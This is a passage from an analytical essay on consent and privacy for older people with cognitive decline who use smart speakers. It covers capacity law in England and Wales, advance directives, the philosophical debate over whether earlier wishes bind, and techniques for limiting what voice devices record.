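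Each card named one part of an information flow, following Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The deck of 27 had one card for the sender (always the participant), four for recipients, four for kinds of data and 18 for conditions. Cuadra laid out a flow, such as sending your doctor your answers to a health questionnaire through Alexa, and asked whether it was appropriate. Then she added conditions, such as the recipient selling the information or keeping it confidential, and asked whether the answer had changed. Because of the pandemic, she did this remotely, moving the cards on a shared screen. She described them aloud to one participant who could not see the screen.

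The table gives the number of participants who found each flow appropriate. "Hesitant" means that the participant was unsure or attached a condition.

| Data | To an Amazon employee or contractor (5 asked) | To a third-party app company (3 asked) | To the participant's doctor (5 asked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the doctor's health questionnaire | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Questions asked of Alexa | 4 | 1 (hesitant) | 1 (hesitant) |
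| List of interests based on Alexa use | 4 (1 hesitant) | 0 | 0 |
| Times of use | 2 (1 hesitant) | 3 (1 hesitant) | 4 (2 hesitant) |

Participants didn't trust doctors with everything. All of them would send a doctor the questionnaire, which none would send to Amazon, but only one was content for the doctor to see their questions, compared with four for Amazon. Nobody wanted the doctor to have a list of their interests. This complicates any plan to send doctors signs of decline from everyday requests, though a patient might feel differently about information with an obvious medical purpose.

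Participants did not know who had access to their data. None connected Amazon's employees with the people who build and monitor Alexa, and most pictured delivery or warehouse workers. "I've really never been to Amazon," one said. Cuadra had to explain that an Amazon employee could be a computer scientist before asking what such a person should see. Participants also blamed Alexa when Spotify played adverts, not realising that another company was responsible. Even the most technically experienced participant, an 85-year-old who managed her own website, was unsure whether anyone could listen in.

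The same woman first said she was at a stage where she didn't care what anyone found out about her, but she then rejected nearly every flow of information on the cards. She did not want her doctor to know what time she had answered the health questionnaire, which a paper form would not have recorded, or whether she used a dating site. Another woman said she had nothing to hide, but worried that her questions would make her look "crazy". She trusted her Echo more than she trusted many people, though anyone with the account's password could have read what she asked it.

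The exercise tired participants. Interviews took between 52 minutes and 2 hours 10 minutes, one needed a second call, and one participant called the exercise "worse than going to school". Four kinds of data and four recipients make 16 flows. There were nine condition cards for flows a participant accepted and nine for flows she rejected, so testing all 16 flows fully would have taken 144 further questions. A real smart speaker involves many more recipients and kinds of data. Cuadra and colleagues reasonably conclude that companies cannot excuse bad default settings by offering users complete control. Someone else has to make most of these choices well, so that the user can concentrate on the few she cares about.

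Five people are enough to show that a misunderstanding exists, but too few to show how common it is. The researchers also sought people from groups that use technology less, so older people in general may be less confused. The researchers set up the Amazon accounts, which gave participants less reason to connect the device with Amazon, but the same is true of Ruth, whose daughter registered her speaker.

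The interviewer's questions also influenced some answers. One man thought it inappropriate for Amazon to see when he used Alexa, until Cuadra asked how he would feel if that helped the company make a better product. He then agreed, as long as Amazon let him say yes or no. He may have agreed because he was better informed by then, or just to be polite.

### Acceptance or missing information

A larger survey suggests that older people may worry less about privacy than younger people. Spangler, Driesse and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy concerns of older adults using voice assistant systems*, questioned 55 people with an average age of 73, about half of whom had MCI, and 60 people with an average age of 36. Participants answered four questions, on a scale from 1 to 10, about how far they trusted voice assistants to protect their data and respect their consent. The older group's average ratings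 were 1.5 to 2.4 points higher. The gap was largest on whether voice assistants used data properly and with consent, where the older group averaged 7.5 and the younger group 5.1.

But these questions measured beliefs about how the systems work. Someone can be confident that her recordings are secure because she has never heard that Amazon's contractors listened to some users' recordings. The two groups were much closer when asked what they wanted. Both averaged 4.8 for comfort with companies monitoring their daily activities, and both thought the data needed strong protection (8.2 for the older group and 8.6 for the younger). The exception was new privacy regulation, which 71% of the older group and 93% of the younger considered critical. This difference is statistically insignificant according to the paper's text, but its table gives a p-value of 0.002, and the group sizes support the table.

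*Privacy Concerns among Older Adults Using Voice Assistant Systems* (Spangler, Driesse and colleagues, 2021), an earlier summary of the older group, also shows the mismatch between belief and comfort. In that group, 71% believed that voice assistants used data with consent, but only 43% were comfortable with daily monitoring. At least 28% therefore believed that data was used with consent but were not comfortable with daily monitoring.

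Missing information probably explains much of the age gap, but the survey can't confirm this because it did not test what people knew. The older participants had also volunteered for a study that used voice assistants to look for cognitive decline, and some may have been thinking of its consent form when they said they were confident. The results do not separate people with MCI from the others.

Some older people would accept data sharing even when well informed. In the Privacy Cards study, participants still accepted some flows to Amazon after Cuadra had explained who its employees were. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a modified version of the cards with 80 people aged 65 to 80 who tried a voice-based care assistant over three days. On a comfort scale from 1 to 7, participants averaged 5.5 for the assistant using their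 data to personalise its support, 5.3 for sharing with clinicians and 5.1 for sharing with care partners, such as relatives or home aides. They were less comfortable with their voice recordings being used or shared (4.9) than their demographic details (5.9). Most had used AI chatbots before, and the group reported few memory problems.

The small difference in ratings does not show that older people trust AI more than their families. The participants rated sharing with people on the second day and use by the assistant on the third, so an extra day of familiarity could explain it. The researchers had also told them that only the research team could access their data. With a commercial assistant, a company receives whatever the user says, and we cannot tell from a rating for "the AI" whether the user would accept that.

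Viranda and colleagues sensibly recommend separate permissions that users can change later. A user could let the assistant use her sleep data but keep it out of summaries for her care partner. With similar permissions, Ruth could let Alexa learn her voice without letting her daughter listen to the recordings.

### The capacity test in England and Wales

Misunderstanding a smart speaker is different from lacking capacity. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make her own decisions until someone shows otherwise, and an unwise choice is not enough to show it. An assessor should go through these steps:

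1. Define the decision. "Can Ruth manage technology?" is too vague.
2. Give her all practicable help, including an explanation that suits her, for example in simple language or with pictures.
3. Find out whether she can understand the relevant information, which includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of saying yes, saying no or not deciding.
4. Find out whether she can retain it for long enough to decide. Forgetting it the next day does not count against her.
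5. Find out whether she can use or weigh it in reaching a decision.
6. Find out whether she can communicate the decision by any means, such as talking, signing or squeezing a hand.
7. If she cannot do one of these things, ask whether an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain is the reason.

According to Age UK's *One minute guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, Ruth lacks capacity only if the assessor finds it more likely than not that she does. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* says a lack of capacity can be temporary, so if an infection were confusing her, any decision that could wait should be postponed. Friends and family can assess capacity for straightforward daily decisions, according to Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, but a health professional may have to assess it for harder ones, such as medical treatment.

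The last step protects people like the participants in Cuadra and colleagues' study, who misunderstood Amazon's role. Nothing suggests that an impairment caused the misunderstanding, and the remedy was a better explanation. A company should not treat its older customers as incapable because its product is confusing.

### Two decisions for Ruth

Suppose Ruth, who now has MCI, wants to set a timer for her eggs. She needs to understand that the speaker will ring after the time she chooses, and to remember this for a few seconds. She can weigh the timer against watching the clock, and she communicates her decision by saying "set a timer for ten minutes". She almost certainly has capacity for this decision, and could keep it well into dementia. If the alarm later puzzled her, that wouldn't mean she had lacked capacity, because she needed to remember the information only while she was deciding.

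When a user gives a smart speaker a command, the command also adds a recording to her speech profile. She may readily talk to the speaker without having decided to let anyone keep the recording.

Suppose Ruth's memory clinic asks to analyse 18 months of her recordings, about 3,700 of them, for signs of decline. She would need to understand that the smart speaker has kept what she said, that software will look for changes in how she talks, and that the result could be wrong. She would also need to know who will see the result, what might follow from it, and that she can refuse and take an ordinary memory test instead. She does not need to know what a speaker embedding is, just as a patient can agree to a brain scan without knowing how the scanner works.

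Retaining all this could be difficult, but she can keep a written page in front of her while she decides. To weigh it, she has to connect it with her own life. If she said, "I'd like to know early so I can sort out my will, but don't tell my daughter yet," she would be weighing it well. If she had just heard one of the recordings and still insisted, because of dementia, that none existed, she probably could not use the information. Communicating a choice is easy for her, though an assessor should be wary if she agrees to two incompatible choices.

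If Ruth has mild cognitive impairment, she could well have capacity for both decisions with some help. If she has moderate dementia, she might be able to decide about the timer but not the analysis.

Ruth's daughter would be a poor choice to assess whether Ruth can consent to the analysis, because she might want to know the result. Software would be no better, because a flag for cognitive decline does not show whether someone can make a particular decision. It would also be circular to analyse Ruth's recordings to find out whether she can consent to their analysis.

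The test also does not separately assess whether Ruth is free to refuse. She could pass every step and still say yes only because her daughter is sitting beside her.

### Aids to understanding

People with early Alzheimer's disease may need help mainly with taking in new information. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, gave 30 patients and 30 people without dementia a structured interview about the disease and a hypothetical treatment. The interview tests abilities similar to those in the English law. After adjustment for age, sex and education, the patients scored significantly lower only on understanding, averaging 5.1 out of 6 compared with 5.5. They did about as well as the people without dementia at applying the information to themselves, reasoning about it and expressing a choice. More than half of these patients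 had university degrees, so the results may be too optimistic for other patients.

Fourteen of the patients also saw a brain scan, a diagram of the drug's effect and the medicine in its box. They averaged 4.9 for understanding, compared with 5.3 for the 16 patients without these aids. The difference was not statistically significant, and with groups this small the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Vossberg and colleagues suggest that the material may have been distracting or overwhelming. All the patients who saw it in a pilot had called it helpful, so asking people whether they like an aid isn't enough to show that it improves their understanding.

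Simpler aids look more promising. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* cites a trial in which a one-page memory and organisation aid helped people with very mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease understand a research study. It also cites work in which Talking Mats, a system of picture symbols, helped people with dementia make everyday decisions.

Repeating the explanation may help too. In one trial that Vossberg and colleagues review, patients understood the information equally well from a slideshow and an improved consent form, and they scored higher after someone explained it again aloud. In another trial, multimedia tools made no significant difference. The evidence is mixed, but reducing what a person has to remember seems more likely to help than adding pictures.

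A smart speaker could give some of this help itself. *Voice-Enabled Privacy Assistant Towards Facilitating Successful Ageing in Smart Homes*, by Aldhafiri, Powell and colleagues, describes an Alexa app that talks users through settings such as how long to keep recordings. Three early testers asked for fewer options because they could not remember them all. Seven people aged 65 to 72 then tried the revised version. Most had not known who could access their data, and their awareness improved after they used the app. But three of the seven had helped to refine it, and the researchers tested awareness straight afterwards, so the study does not show how much participants remembered later.

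Researchers do not always report giving such help. *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research* examined a random sample of 24 studies in England and Wales that included people with dementia. Only 13 described a consent process, and three used accessible information sheets. Some of the others may have taken care over consent without reporting it.

For Ruth, a single page and an unhurried conversation would be a good start. A nurse could play her one of her own recordings, explain what the clinic wants to do with the rest, and ask her to put it in her own words. The nurse could then correct any mistakes and ask again. Ruth's daughter could leave the room for part of the conversation so that Ruth can refuse without disappointing her. A memory clinic can find the half hour this might take for a patient it is already treating, but Amazon never meets Ruth, and the account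 is in her daughter's name.

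## Consent after the ability to decide declines

At 80, Ruth has mild cognitive impairment. After listening to one of her own recordings with a nurse, she agrees to let the memory clinic analyse her speech every month, using recordings from a smart speaker in her kitchen. At 83, she has moderate dementia and cannot follow an explanation of what the clinic does. The speaker is still recording and her signed form is still on file, but she no longer remembers giving consent, and nobody else can withdraw it.

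Saunders and colleagues find no consensus on how to involve people in long-term speech assessments when their capacity may decline during that time. The difficulty grows because, as Lahr and colleagues observe of sensors in dementia care, people need more monitoring as they become less able to consent to it.

### Past recordings, new recordings and new uses

Whether Ruth's consent still counts depends on what the clinic wants to do. Keeping the three years of recordings she agreed to, for the purpose she chose, does not affect her daily life, and her decision at 80 is the best evidence of what she would want. If the clinic continues recording tonight, Ruth may now dislike the speaker that records her, and she can still show it. New uses of old recordings are harder to judge because her consent form may not mention them and she cannot react to a program running on a distant server.

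Researchers can easily overlook the problem with new uses of old recordings. When the *DementiaBank-Emotion* team labelled emotions in old recordings, they reasoned that they were adding information to existing data, not studying people anew, and their university exempted the project from full ethics review. But the project created a record of how each speaker had supposedly felt. The raters could not settle on a label for 137 of the 752 remarks by people with Alzheimer's disease, compared with 9 of 740 by healthy speakers. They also had to judge whether a patient's laugh was happy or helpless, which the patient might have been able to tell them when the recording was made.

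When a person refuses new recordings, the clinic still has to decide what to do with the old ones. If Ruth starts objecting to the speaker, the clinic can stop recording at once. It can also lock the old recordings instead of deleting them while it finds out what she would have wanted, because deletion is permanent.

### Repeated consent checks

The simplest response is for the clinic to ask Ruth for consent again on dates fixed in advance, perhaps every six months, and whenever her diagnosis or the purpose of the analysis changes. Each time, a member of staff would explain the recording again, ask separately about old recordings, new ones and any new use, and apply the capacity test to each decision. Ruth's latest answer replaces the earlier one as long as she can decide. After that, the clinic needs some other basis for continuing.

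Consent checks remind people that a device is recording and give them a routine chance to change their minds. In research, they need not take much time. The *Cog-TiPRO* team, which studied Alexa commands, met its participants seven times in 18 months, so a few minutes of each session might have been enough. Scheduled checks also work better than checks made only when somebody becomes worried, which would miss a decline that nobody notices.

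But a woman who says yes out of habit or politeness can pass every check without thinking about what she is agreeing to. Checks also stop working once people can no longer answer questions about their data. For most participants in the Bristol television project, for example, that will happen long before the storage period ends. Amazon would have trouble even starting such checks, because a reminder about Ruth's speaker would go to her daughter, who holds the account.

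### Assent and dissent

When Ruth can no longer consent, she can still show willingness (assent) or unwillingness (dissent). Saunders and colleagues describe how researchers in Scotland establish and record assent at each study visit, even after capacity has diminished. This fits both the Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000 and Good Clinical Practice, an international standard for trials. Assent alone is not enough under the Act, which also requires consent from a guardian or welfare attorney, or from the nearest relative if there is neither. Researchers cannot include an adult who shows unwillingness.

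Relatives have a weaker role in England and Wales. For most research other than drug trials, the Mental Capacity Act requires approval from an ethics committee and advice from a consultee, usually a relative or unpaid carer, on what the participant would have wanted. The consultee does not consent on the participant's behalf. Researchers normally have to withdraw the participant if the consultee advises that they would have refused, or if the participant shows in any way that they want to stop. If the research offers the participant no benefit, it must also carry negligible risk and not interfere significantly with their privacy. The privacy condition is hard to meet when a microphone records in someone's kitchen.

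A person can dissent by saying no, covering the microphone, repeatedly leaving the room, or going silent when they used to chat. Staff need help from people who know the person to interpret these signs. For example, someone who switches off the recording device at night may not be objecting if they have always switched appliances off at night. When staff see a possible objection, they should pause the recording, write down what the person did and who was there, and try again another day. If the person does it again or is plainly distressed, staff should treat it as a refusal.

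Relying on dissent works best with a researcher in the room. During a study visit, the participant can refuse a task, such as naming animals for a minute. Passive collection involves no task to refuse, and Ruth cannot object to a microphone she has forgotten about. Lahr and colleagues warn that people are more likely to forget sensors they barely see, but they still recommend unobtrusive ones because visible equipment can stigmatise a patient. That is reasonable for a bed-exit alarm. With a microphone, the clinic should accept some visibility, such as a light, a spoken reminder and an off switch that Ruth can reach.

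### Opt-out consent

Saunders and colleagues report that opt-in consent leads to low recruitment, and suggest opt-out consent "where appropriate". In their experience of the UK health system, an opt-out approach may improve engagement if researchers communicate clearly. They give no recruitment figures, but low recruitment is a serious concern because many detectors are trained on small datasets.

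For people with failing memories, silence is very poor evidence of agreement. For example, a clinic might write to 100 patients. If they have to opt in, 30 might return the form. If they have to opt out, 10 might return it, and the clinic would enrol the other 90. Some of the extra 60 would not mind taking part, but others would have lost the letter, forgotten it or not understood it, and the clinic could not tell from the recruitment figure how many were willing. Memory loss makes all three problems more likely, so opt-out consent would most easily enrol the patients least able to refuse.

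Opt-out consent could be appropriate for reusing speech tests that a clinic has already recorded, if an ethics committee has approved the use and staff tell patients about it in person. It is not appropriate for putting a microphone in someone's home. A clinic that wants more participants could instead ask every patient at an appointment to choose yes or no, with neither box ticked in advance. The clinic would then not lose participants who forget to answer a letter, or treat their silence as consent.

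### Advance directives

A better proposal from Saunders and colleagues is the advance research directive, in which people in the early stages of dementia state, while they still have capacity, what research they would accept later. Saunders and colleagues compare it to organ donation, where people make their wishes known in advance. The comparison does not support opt-out consent, because England's opt-out system for organ donation excludes adults who were unable to understand it for a significant period before death. Ruth's situation also differs from a dead donor's in an important way, because she can still object.

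A useful directive would be specific. Ruth might write that the clinic may study her recordings for signs of dementia until she is 90, but that no company may have them. She might add that her daughter may see the results only after Ruth has heard them, and that if Ruth unplugs the speaker, people should leave it unplugged.

Ruth cannot foresee every use of her recordings. Saunders and colleagues want directives to be as informed as possible and to cover as many future uses as possible, but when a form covers more uses, the person signing it learns less about each. Limits on who may use the recordings and for what purpose will probably stay relevant longer than a list of methods. A directive also has no effect if the people handling the recordings never see it, and Ruth has no obvious way to file one with Amazon.

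In England and Wales, a written refusal carries more legal weight than written consent given in advance. An advance decision binds doctors only when it refuses medical treatment. Ruth's other wishes would form an advance statement, which the people deciding for her must consider but may override. In research covered by the Mental Capacity Act, however, researchers may not act against any statement of hers that they know about, unless she withdrew it.

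When someone may lack the capacity to decide whether to join a study, Saunders and colleagues would give her past wishes, personality and identity priority over what others consider generically best for her. This is close to the usual order in medical law and ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, a decision-maker should follow any advance directive, otherwise reconstruct what the patient would have chosen (substituted judgment), and turn to her best interests only when nobody knows enough about her to do so. English law uses best interests throughout, but the decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, so this standard is not generic either. Deciding is harder when those past and present wishes conflict.

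### Whether an earlier wish binds the later self

Philosophers have argued about this conflict since the 1980s, mostly in life-and-death cases. The best-known example is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and seemed very happy. Philosophers debate whether her doctors should let her die if she had once signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment.

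The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that the earlier wish binds. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. The person with dementia is the same person who made the earlier decision. If this is wrong, he concedes, many of his conclusions fall.
2. Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. It cannot rest on people knowing their own interests best, because it also protects smokers who wish they did not smoke and patients who turn down treatment so that others can have it.
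3. How someone lives with dementia affects the character of her whole life, so she has reason to decide about it in advance.
4. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general capacity to direct her life by a coherent set of values, so her later wishes cannot cancel the decision.
5. Other people's respect for her autonomy therefore requires them to follow it, even against her pleas, unless she changed her mind while she was still in charge of her life.

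Dworkin supports the fourth step with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If he is clear-headed when he begs for blood, doctors should give it, because he has changed his mind. But if an accident has temporarily deranged him and he will be appalled when he recovers, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy even though he is asking for it. His later regret cannot be the whole explanation, since doctors should give a clear-headed man blood even if they know he will regret it tomorrow. The difference is that the deranged man lacks the capacity to revise his decision.

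The example is persuasive, but it may not apply to dementia. The Jehovah's Witness will recover and have to live with having received the transfusion, so his regret may be relevant, though not decisive. A woman with advanced dementia will not regain the ability to judge whoever overrode her directive.

In her 1986 article *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser criticised the accepted legal standards for such patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she raises two objections. First, after a drastic psychological change, the patient may no longer be the same individual. Second, a decision made today can affect only the present and future, so it is pointless to serve interests that the patient has left behind.

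In his later work, Dworkin answers the second objection by separating experiential interests, such as enjoying a game, from critical interests, which concern whether the things a person values come about. A child's wish to enjoy her dolls is experiential, so nobody can satisfy it once she is an adult. A dead sailor's interest in his boat can be critical, and people can preserve the boat for his sake if he cared about the boat itself and not only about the pleasure of sailing it.

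Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, adds that people overestimate how much illness will harm their well-being, and that patients often adapt to lives they once dreaded. Dworkin already accepts that people judge badly about circumstances they have never experienced, but thinks this does not matter if the point of autonomy is to shape one's own life. However, he also requires that the patient actually made a past decision with their present circumstances in mind. Someone with a badly mistaken picture of dementia has arguably not done this, so the objection is relevant even if we accept Dworkin's view of autonomy. Dresser would keep directives but limit them, and would have families and doctors reject options that are painful or distressing to the patient now.

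The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts most of Dworkin's framework but denies that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She also disputes the fourth step of his argument. His account of autonomy combines two abilities, holding values and acting on them, and dementia can destroy the second long before the first. A woman with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease may still care deeply about her family while being too confused to arrange a visit. On Jaworska's view, her present values keep their authority, and the decision-maker should help her act on them.

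### A woman who unplugs the device

At 83, Ruth starts unplugging the speaker most evenings. Her daughter plugs it back in each morning, pointing out that Ruth signed the form.

Somebody should first ask Ruth why. Perhaps the light bothers her, or a voice from an empty room frightens her, and moving the speaker would help. If she says, "They're listening to me", she is right. She may have capacity for this decision, which is much simpler than the one about analysing her speech. If she can understand and weigh that the speaker keeps what she says and that unplugging it stops this, her refusal is decisive.

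If Ruth lacks capacity, even Dworkin's argument gives her daughter little help. Ruth's form permits the clinic to record her, but it does not instruct anyone to continue over her objections. Margo's imagined directive, by contrast, instructs doctors to withhold treatment. Dworkin's argument would apply if Ruth had written, "Keep it on even if I complain, because I want researchers to hear the whole illness." She would then have decided in advance that her later objections should not stop the recording. Dresser's approach would require her daughter to consider how the daily struggle over the plug is affecting Ruth now.

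Jaworska would ask whether Ruth still values not being overheard. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she argues that substantial present interests should outweigh relatively minor earlier ones, even when a patient has lost much more than Ruth has. The entry also covers the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who thinks the ability to control one's own experience by choosing deserves protection in itself. Pulling out a plug is a clear exercise of that ability. The later *Advance Directives* replaces weighing autonomy against beneficence with a test of what is authentic to the person, so it would matter whether Ruth had always hated eavesdroppers.

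The smart speaker should stay unplugged. Researchers lose some data, but the clinic can still study the recordings it has. If Ruth relied on the smart speaker to call for help after a fall, her family could give her an alarm without a microphone.

The theories disagree more sharply in the reverse case. Suppose Ruth wrote at 78 that no company was ever to keep her voice, and at 83 she loves chatting to a companion robot that stores everything. Her present enjoyment is a reason to let her keep using the robot, even though her earlier decision forbids it. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes the view that it is nonsense to claim that privacy affects the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment. If that is right, a decision-maker who looks only at Ruth's present interests may find no privacy left to protect, and her earlier wish is the only reason against the recordings.

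Unlike Margo's doctors, Ruth's family may not have to choose between what she wanted at 78 and what she wants at 83, because a robot can talk to her without keeping the conversation. If this one cannot, the manufacturer has created the conflict, and the family should look for another robot before they override either wish.

### Relatives and care homes that choose the device

In England and Wales, being Ruth's daughter or owning the account does not give someone general authority to decide for her. Ruth can appoint an attorney while she has capacity, a court can appoint a deputy, and otherwise the people caring for her can make everyday decisions in her best interests. A substitute decision-maker who knows her well can respond to events that no directive foresaw, but may still have to guess what Ruth would have chosen. Dworkin argues that a choice that merely fits a patient's past character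 can help show what is good for her, but lacks the authority of a decision she actually made.

Lahr and colleagues are too quick to favour monitoring when they think it justifiable to assume that sensor data should be stored and analysed for the sake of a patient's health. This assumption is reasonable for a radar sensor that cannot identify anyone and alerts a nurse down the corridor. A microphone identifies Ruth and records what she told her sister, so the same assumption would need much better evidence about Ruth herself.

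The substitute decision-maker often benefits from the technology too. *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* (Salai, Kirton and colleagues, 2022) describes a British woman whose family phoned every day to remind her to take her tablets. She would say she had taken them, but they would arrive to find she had not. A professional supplied an Alexa device with a screen, which lets the family "drop in" by video and watch her take them. In another home, the researchers tested a system that used a human voice to prompt a woman with advanced dementia when she entered a food storage area. Her son was her carer, a participant in the study, and the consultee for her involvement.

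The son stood to gain from anything that made caring easier, and he also spoke for his mother about whether to try it. Nothing suggests that he acted badly, and pandemic rules limited contact to people providing direct care. Salai and colleagues point out that UK law requires the least restrictive intervention for someone who lacks capacity, and that monitoring arguably restricts a person less than moving her out of her home. It often does, but there are alternatives besides a care home. The woman with the tablets might have managed with a dispenser that opens at set hours, which would not have let her family see into her kitchen.

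A care home that buys such a system has even more at stake. Monitoring might let it employ fewer night staff, and recordings might reveal its own neglect, so it has reasons both to install microphones and to control which recordings are kept. Lahr and colleagues add that manufacturers may want as much data as possible to improve their products and sales, while they use their terms of use to shift responsibility to the customer.

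Excluding relatives would usually make matters worse, because they know the person best. Dividing the roles would be better. Ruth's daughter could choose the speaker and pay for it, while somebody who receives no reports, such as Ruth's sister or an independent advocate, regularly reviews whether to keep it. Who can see the results should be decided separately. Saunders and colleagues find no consensus on whether care partners should see them, so paying for a device should not automatically give someone access to information about Ruth's decline.

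### Supported decisions and Article 12

Ruth's daughter makes a substitute decision if she decides how to answer the clinic's request on Ruth's behalf. In a supported decision, Ruth decides for herself with her daughter's help, such as going through the one-page summary with her, reminding her what she said last week and helping her telephone the clinic.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and obliges states to provide access to the support they may need to exercise it. States must also provide safeguards that respect the person's "rights, will and preferences" and prevent conflicts of interest and undue influence. If Ruth's daughter received the reports and were also her only supporter, the arrangement would fit that standard poorly.

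In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention went further and interpreted Article 12 as requiring states to replace substitute decision-making altogether. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of her best interests. Several governments reject this reading, and England and Wales still allow substitute decisions.

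The difference is large while Ruth has MCI, because a daughter who decides for her would be taking over something she can do with help. Ruth must also be supported if she refuses. In *Personalized Technological Support for Informal Caregivers of Older People with Dementia* (Gris, D'Amen and colleagues, 2023), Italian professionals noted that people with MCI could refuse monitoring, even by their own carers. One said that such patients are often unwilling to be controlled. The focus groups included only seven professionals, three carers and two people with dementia, so they provide little evidence of what patients think.

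If Ruth eventually stops speaking, somebody will have to interpret her wishes, which will be hard to distinguish from deciding for her. The committee's standard would still require the interpreter to look for Ruth's own attitude to privacy before considering whether monitoring might benefit her. But Article 12 does not say whether her earlier will or her present preferences should prevail if they conflict, so it does not resolve Dworkin's dispute with his critics.

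### Spouses, carers and visitors

Ruth's consent covers only her own speech. Saunders and colleagues encourage relatives to take part in familiar conversations because these produce spontaneous speech, but the microphone then records the relatives too. A husband would be in the most difficult position, because he cannot avoid being recorded in his own kitchen, and over the years the archive might also show his decline.

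Paid carers may be unable to refuse being recorded without losing work. Lahr and colleagues note that sensor records could help protect patients from abuse and staff from false accusations, but they distinguish this from keeping detailed records of time in the recreation room. They recommend telling visitors about the monitoring if the recordings might identify them, while avoiding signs outside the patient's door that would reveal it to passers-by. Staff could do both by telling visitors before they go in.

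Software could try to keep only the speech that matches Ruth's voiceprint, but it would have to analyse each visitor's voice and would sometimes keep a visitor's remarks by mistake. A mute button is cruder but more dependable, if visitors know about it. The clinic should ask anyone who lives with Ruth for their own consent, and should not compute scores for anyone who has not given it. If a visitor objects later, the clinic may still have to choose between keeping her words and deleting an exchange that Ruth wanted to preserve.

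### Automatic stops and the first sign of decline

Repeated checks, directives and substitute decisions all depend on someone acting. An automatic stop ends recording and new analysis on a fixed date unless someone with proper authority renews them. Recording then stops even if Ruth forgets the form, her daughter is busy and the clinic loses its funding.

An automatic stop can also do harm. It should end the storage and analysis of speech but leave Ruth's timers and reminders working, and her family needs a warning if any safety alert depends on the recordings. In research, an automatic stop could remove participants just as they begin to decline, leaving data mostly from people who stayed well. Researchers would lose fewer participants if they used a directive that authorises renewal, involved a consultee and kept watching for dissent.

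Stopping when capacity fails may seem more sensible than stopping on an arbitrary date, but it requires someone to notice the change, which may appear first in the speech profile. Suppose the clinic's software detects in March that Ruth's pauses have doubled. If the clinic acts on this, it uses the profile to judge whether it still has permission to build the profile. If it ignores the finding, it continues to record a woman who may no longer understand what she agreed to. A company that does not yet look for decline would have to start a more intrusive analysis to protect its customers' consent.

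The clinic can prepare for this by asking Ruth at 80 what it should do about a worrying result and whom it may tell. It should treat such a result as a reason to visit her, not as a finding about her capacity, because many flags are false alarms and many people with MCI can still make this decision. New uses can wait until the visit. Decisions Ruth has already made should stand in the meantime, because a change in her pauses in March does not show that she lacked capacity in February.

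Ruth's daughter should not be able to use the score to dismiss Ruth's objection either. Otherwise the recordings Ruth is trying to stop would become the reason for ignoring her. A fixed date avoids much of this problem because it applies to everyone, impaired or not, and nobody has to analyse Ruth's speech to know when it has arrived.

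## Collecting less and keeping it for less time

An automatic stop limits how long a speech profile grows, but designers can also limit what goes into it. Data minimisation means collecting, using and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. European and British law require it. In practice, it involves a series of choices, from whether a device needs a microphone to what a company does with a score after deleting the audio.

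### Whether and when to record

Ruth could time her eggs with a wind-up kitchen timer, which records nothing. She would lose the convenience of setting a timer by voice, which matters if her hands are stiff or her sight is poor.

If Ruth needs a voice device, a wake word keeps most household talk out of her profile. Amazon says the audio an Echo sends includes a fraction of a second from before the word. Follow Up Mode weakens the protection because it lets people make further requests without repeating the wake word, so a remark Ruth makes to a visitor just after a request could also reach Amazon. Amazon turns this mode on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant.

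A button that starts each recording is stricter, because sound from a television can't trigger it. But Ruth would have to reach it, which she might not manage after a fall. Echo devices also have a button that cuts the power to the microphones, but it protects a private conversation only if Ruth remembers to press it beforehand.

Companions that start conversations also need a rule for when nobody answers. ElliQ, a robot for Americans aged 60 and over, asks a question, lights a ring on its head and listens for a few seconds. If there is no reply, it turns off its microphones, according to the ElliQ website.

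### Removing speech at the microphone

A monitor that has to listen all day can't rely on a wake word, but many of the sounds it needs to detect are not speech. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (Nicolaou and Efstratiou, 2026) describes software built to suppress speech before a system stores or analyses the sound.

Their work grew out of a year-long project that used microphones in three care homes to assess how residents with dementia walked and how likely they were to fall. Residents and carers hesitated to consent because the microphones could capture conversations. The project therefore stopped capturing audio whenever software detected speech, but this meant that a radio in the background could leave much of a resident's day uncaptured.

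The new software works in four steps:

1. It cuts the sound into overlapping slices of 32 milliseconds and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice.
2. A neural network gives every point in this grid a number between 0 and 1, with low numbers where it detects speech.
3. The software multiplies each strength by its number, so a point with 0.1 keeps a tenth of its strength.
4. It turns the grid back into audio.

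Nicolaou and Efstratiou's network can preserve the clatter of a pan while someone is talking, if the two sounds are on different frequencies. They trained it on everyday sounds mixed with public recordings of people reading aloud, so they did not have to record speech in the homes they wanted to protect.

The table gives their results for speech 5 decibels louder than the background. The first three rows are based on a collection of short environmental sounds, and the last on recordings of one person's week in a holiday home.

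| Measure | Unprocessed | Muted during speech | Speech removed | No speech added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that Whisper recognised | 89.0% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| EER for matching the speaker | 5.5% | 49.6% | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| F1 for recognising sounds | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
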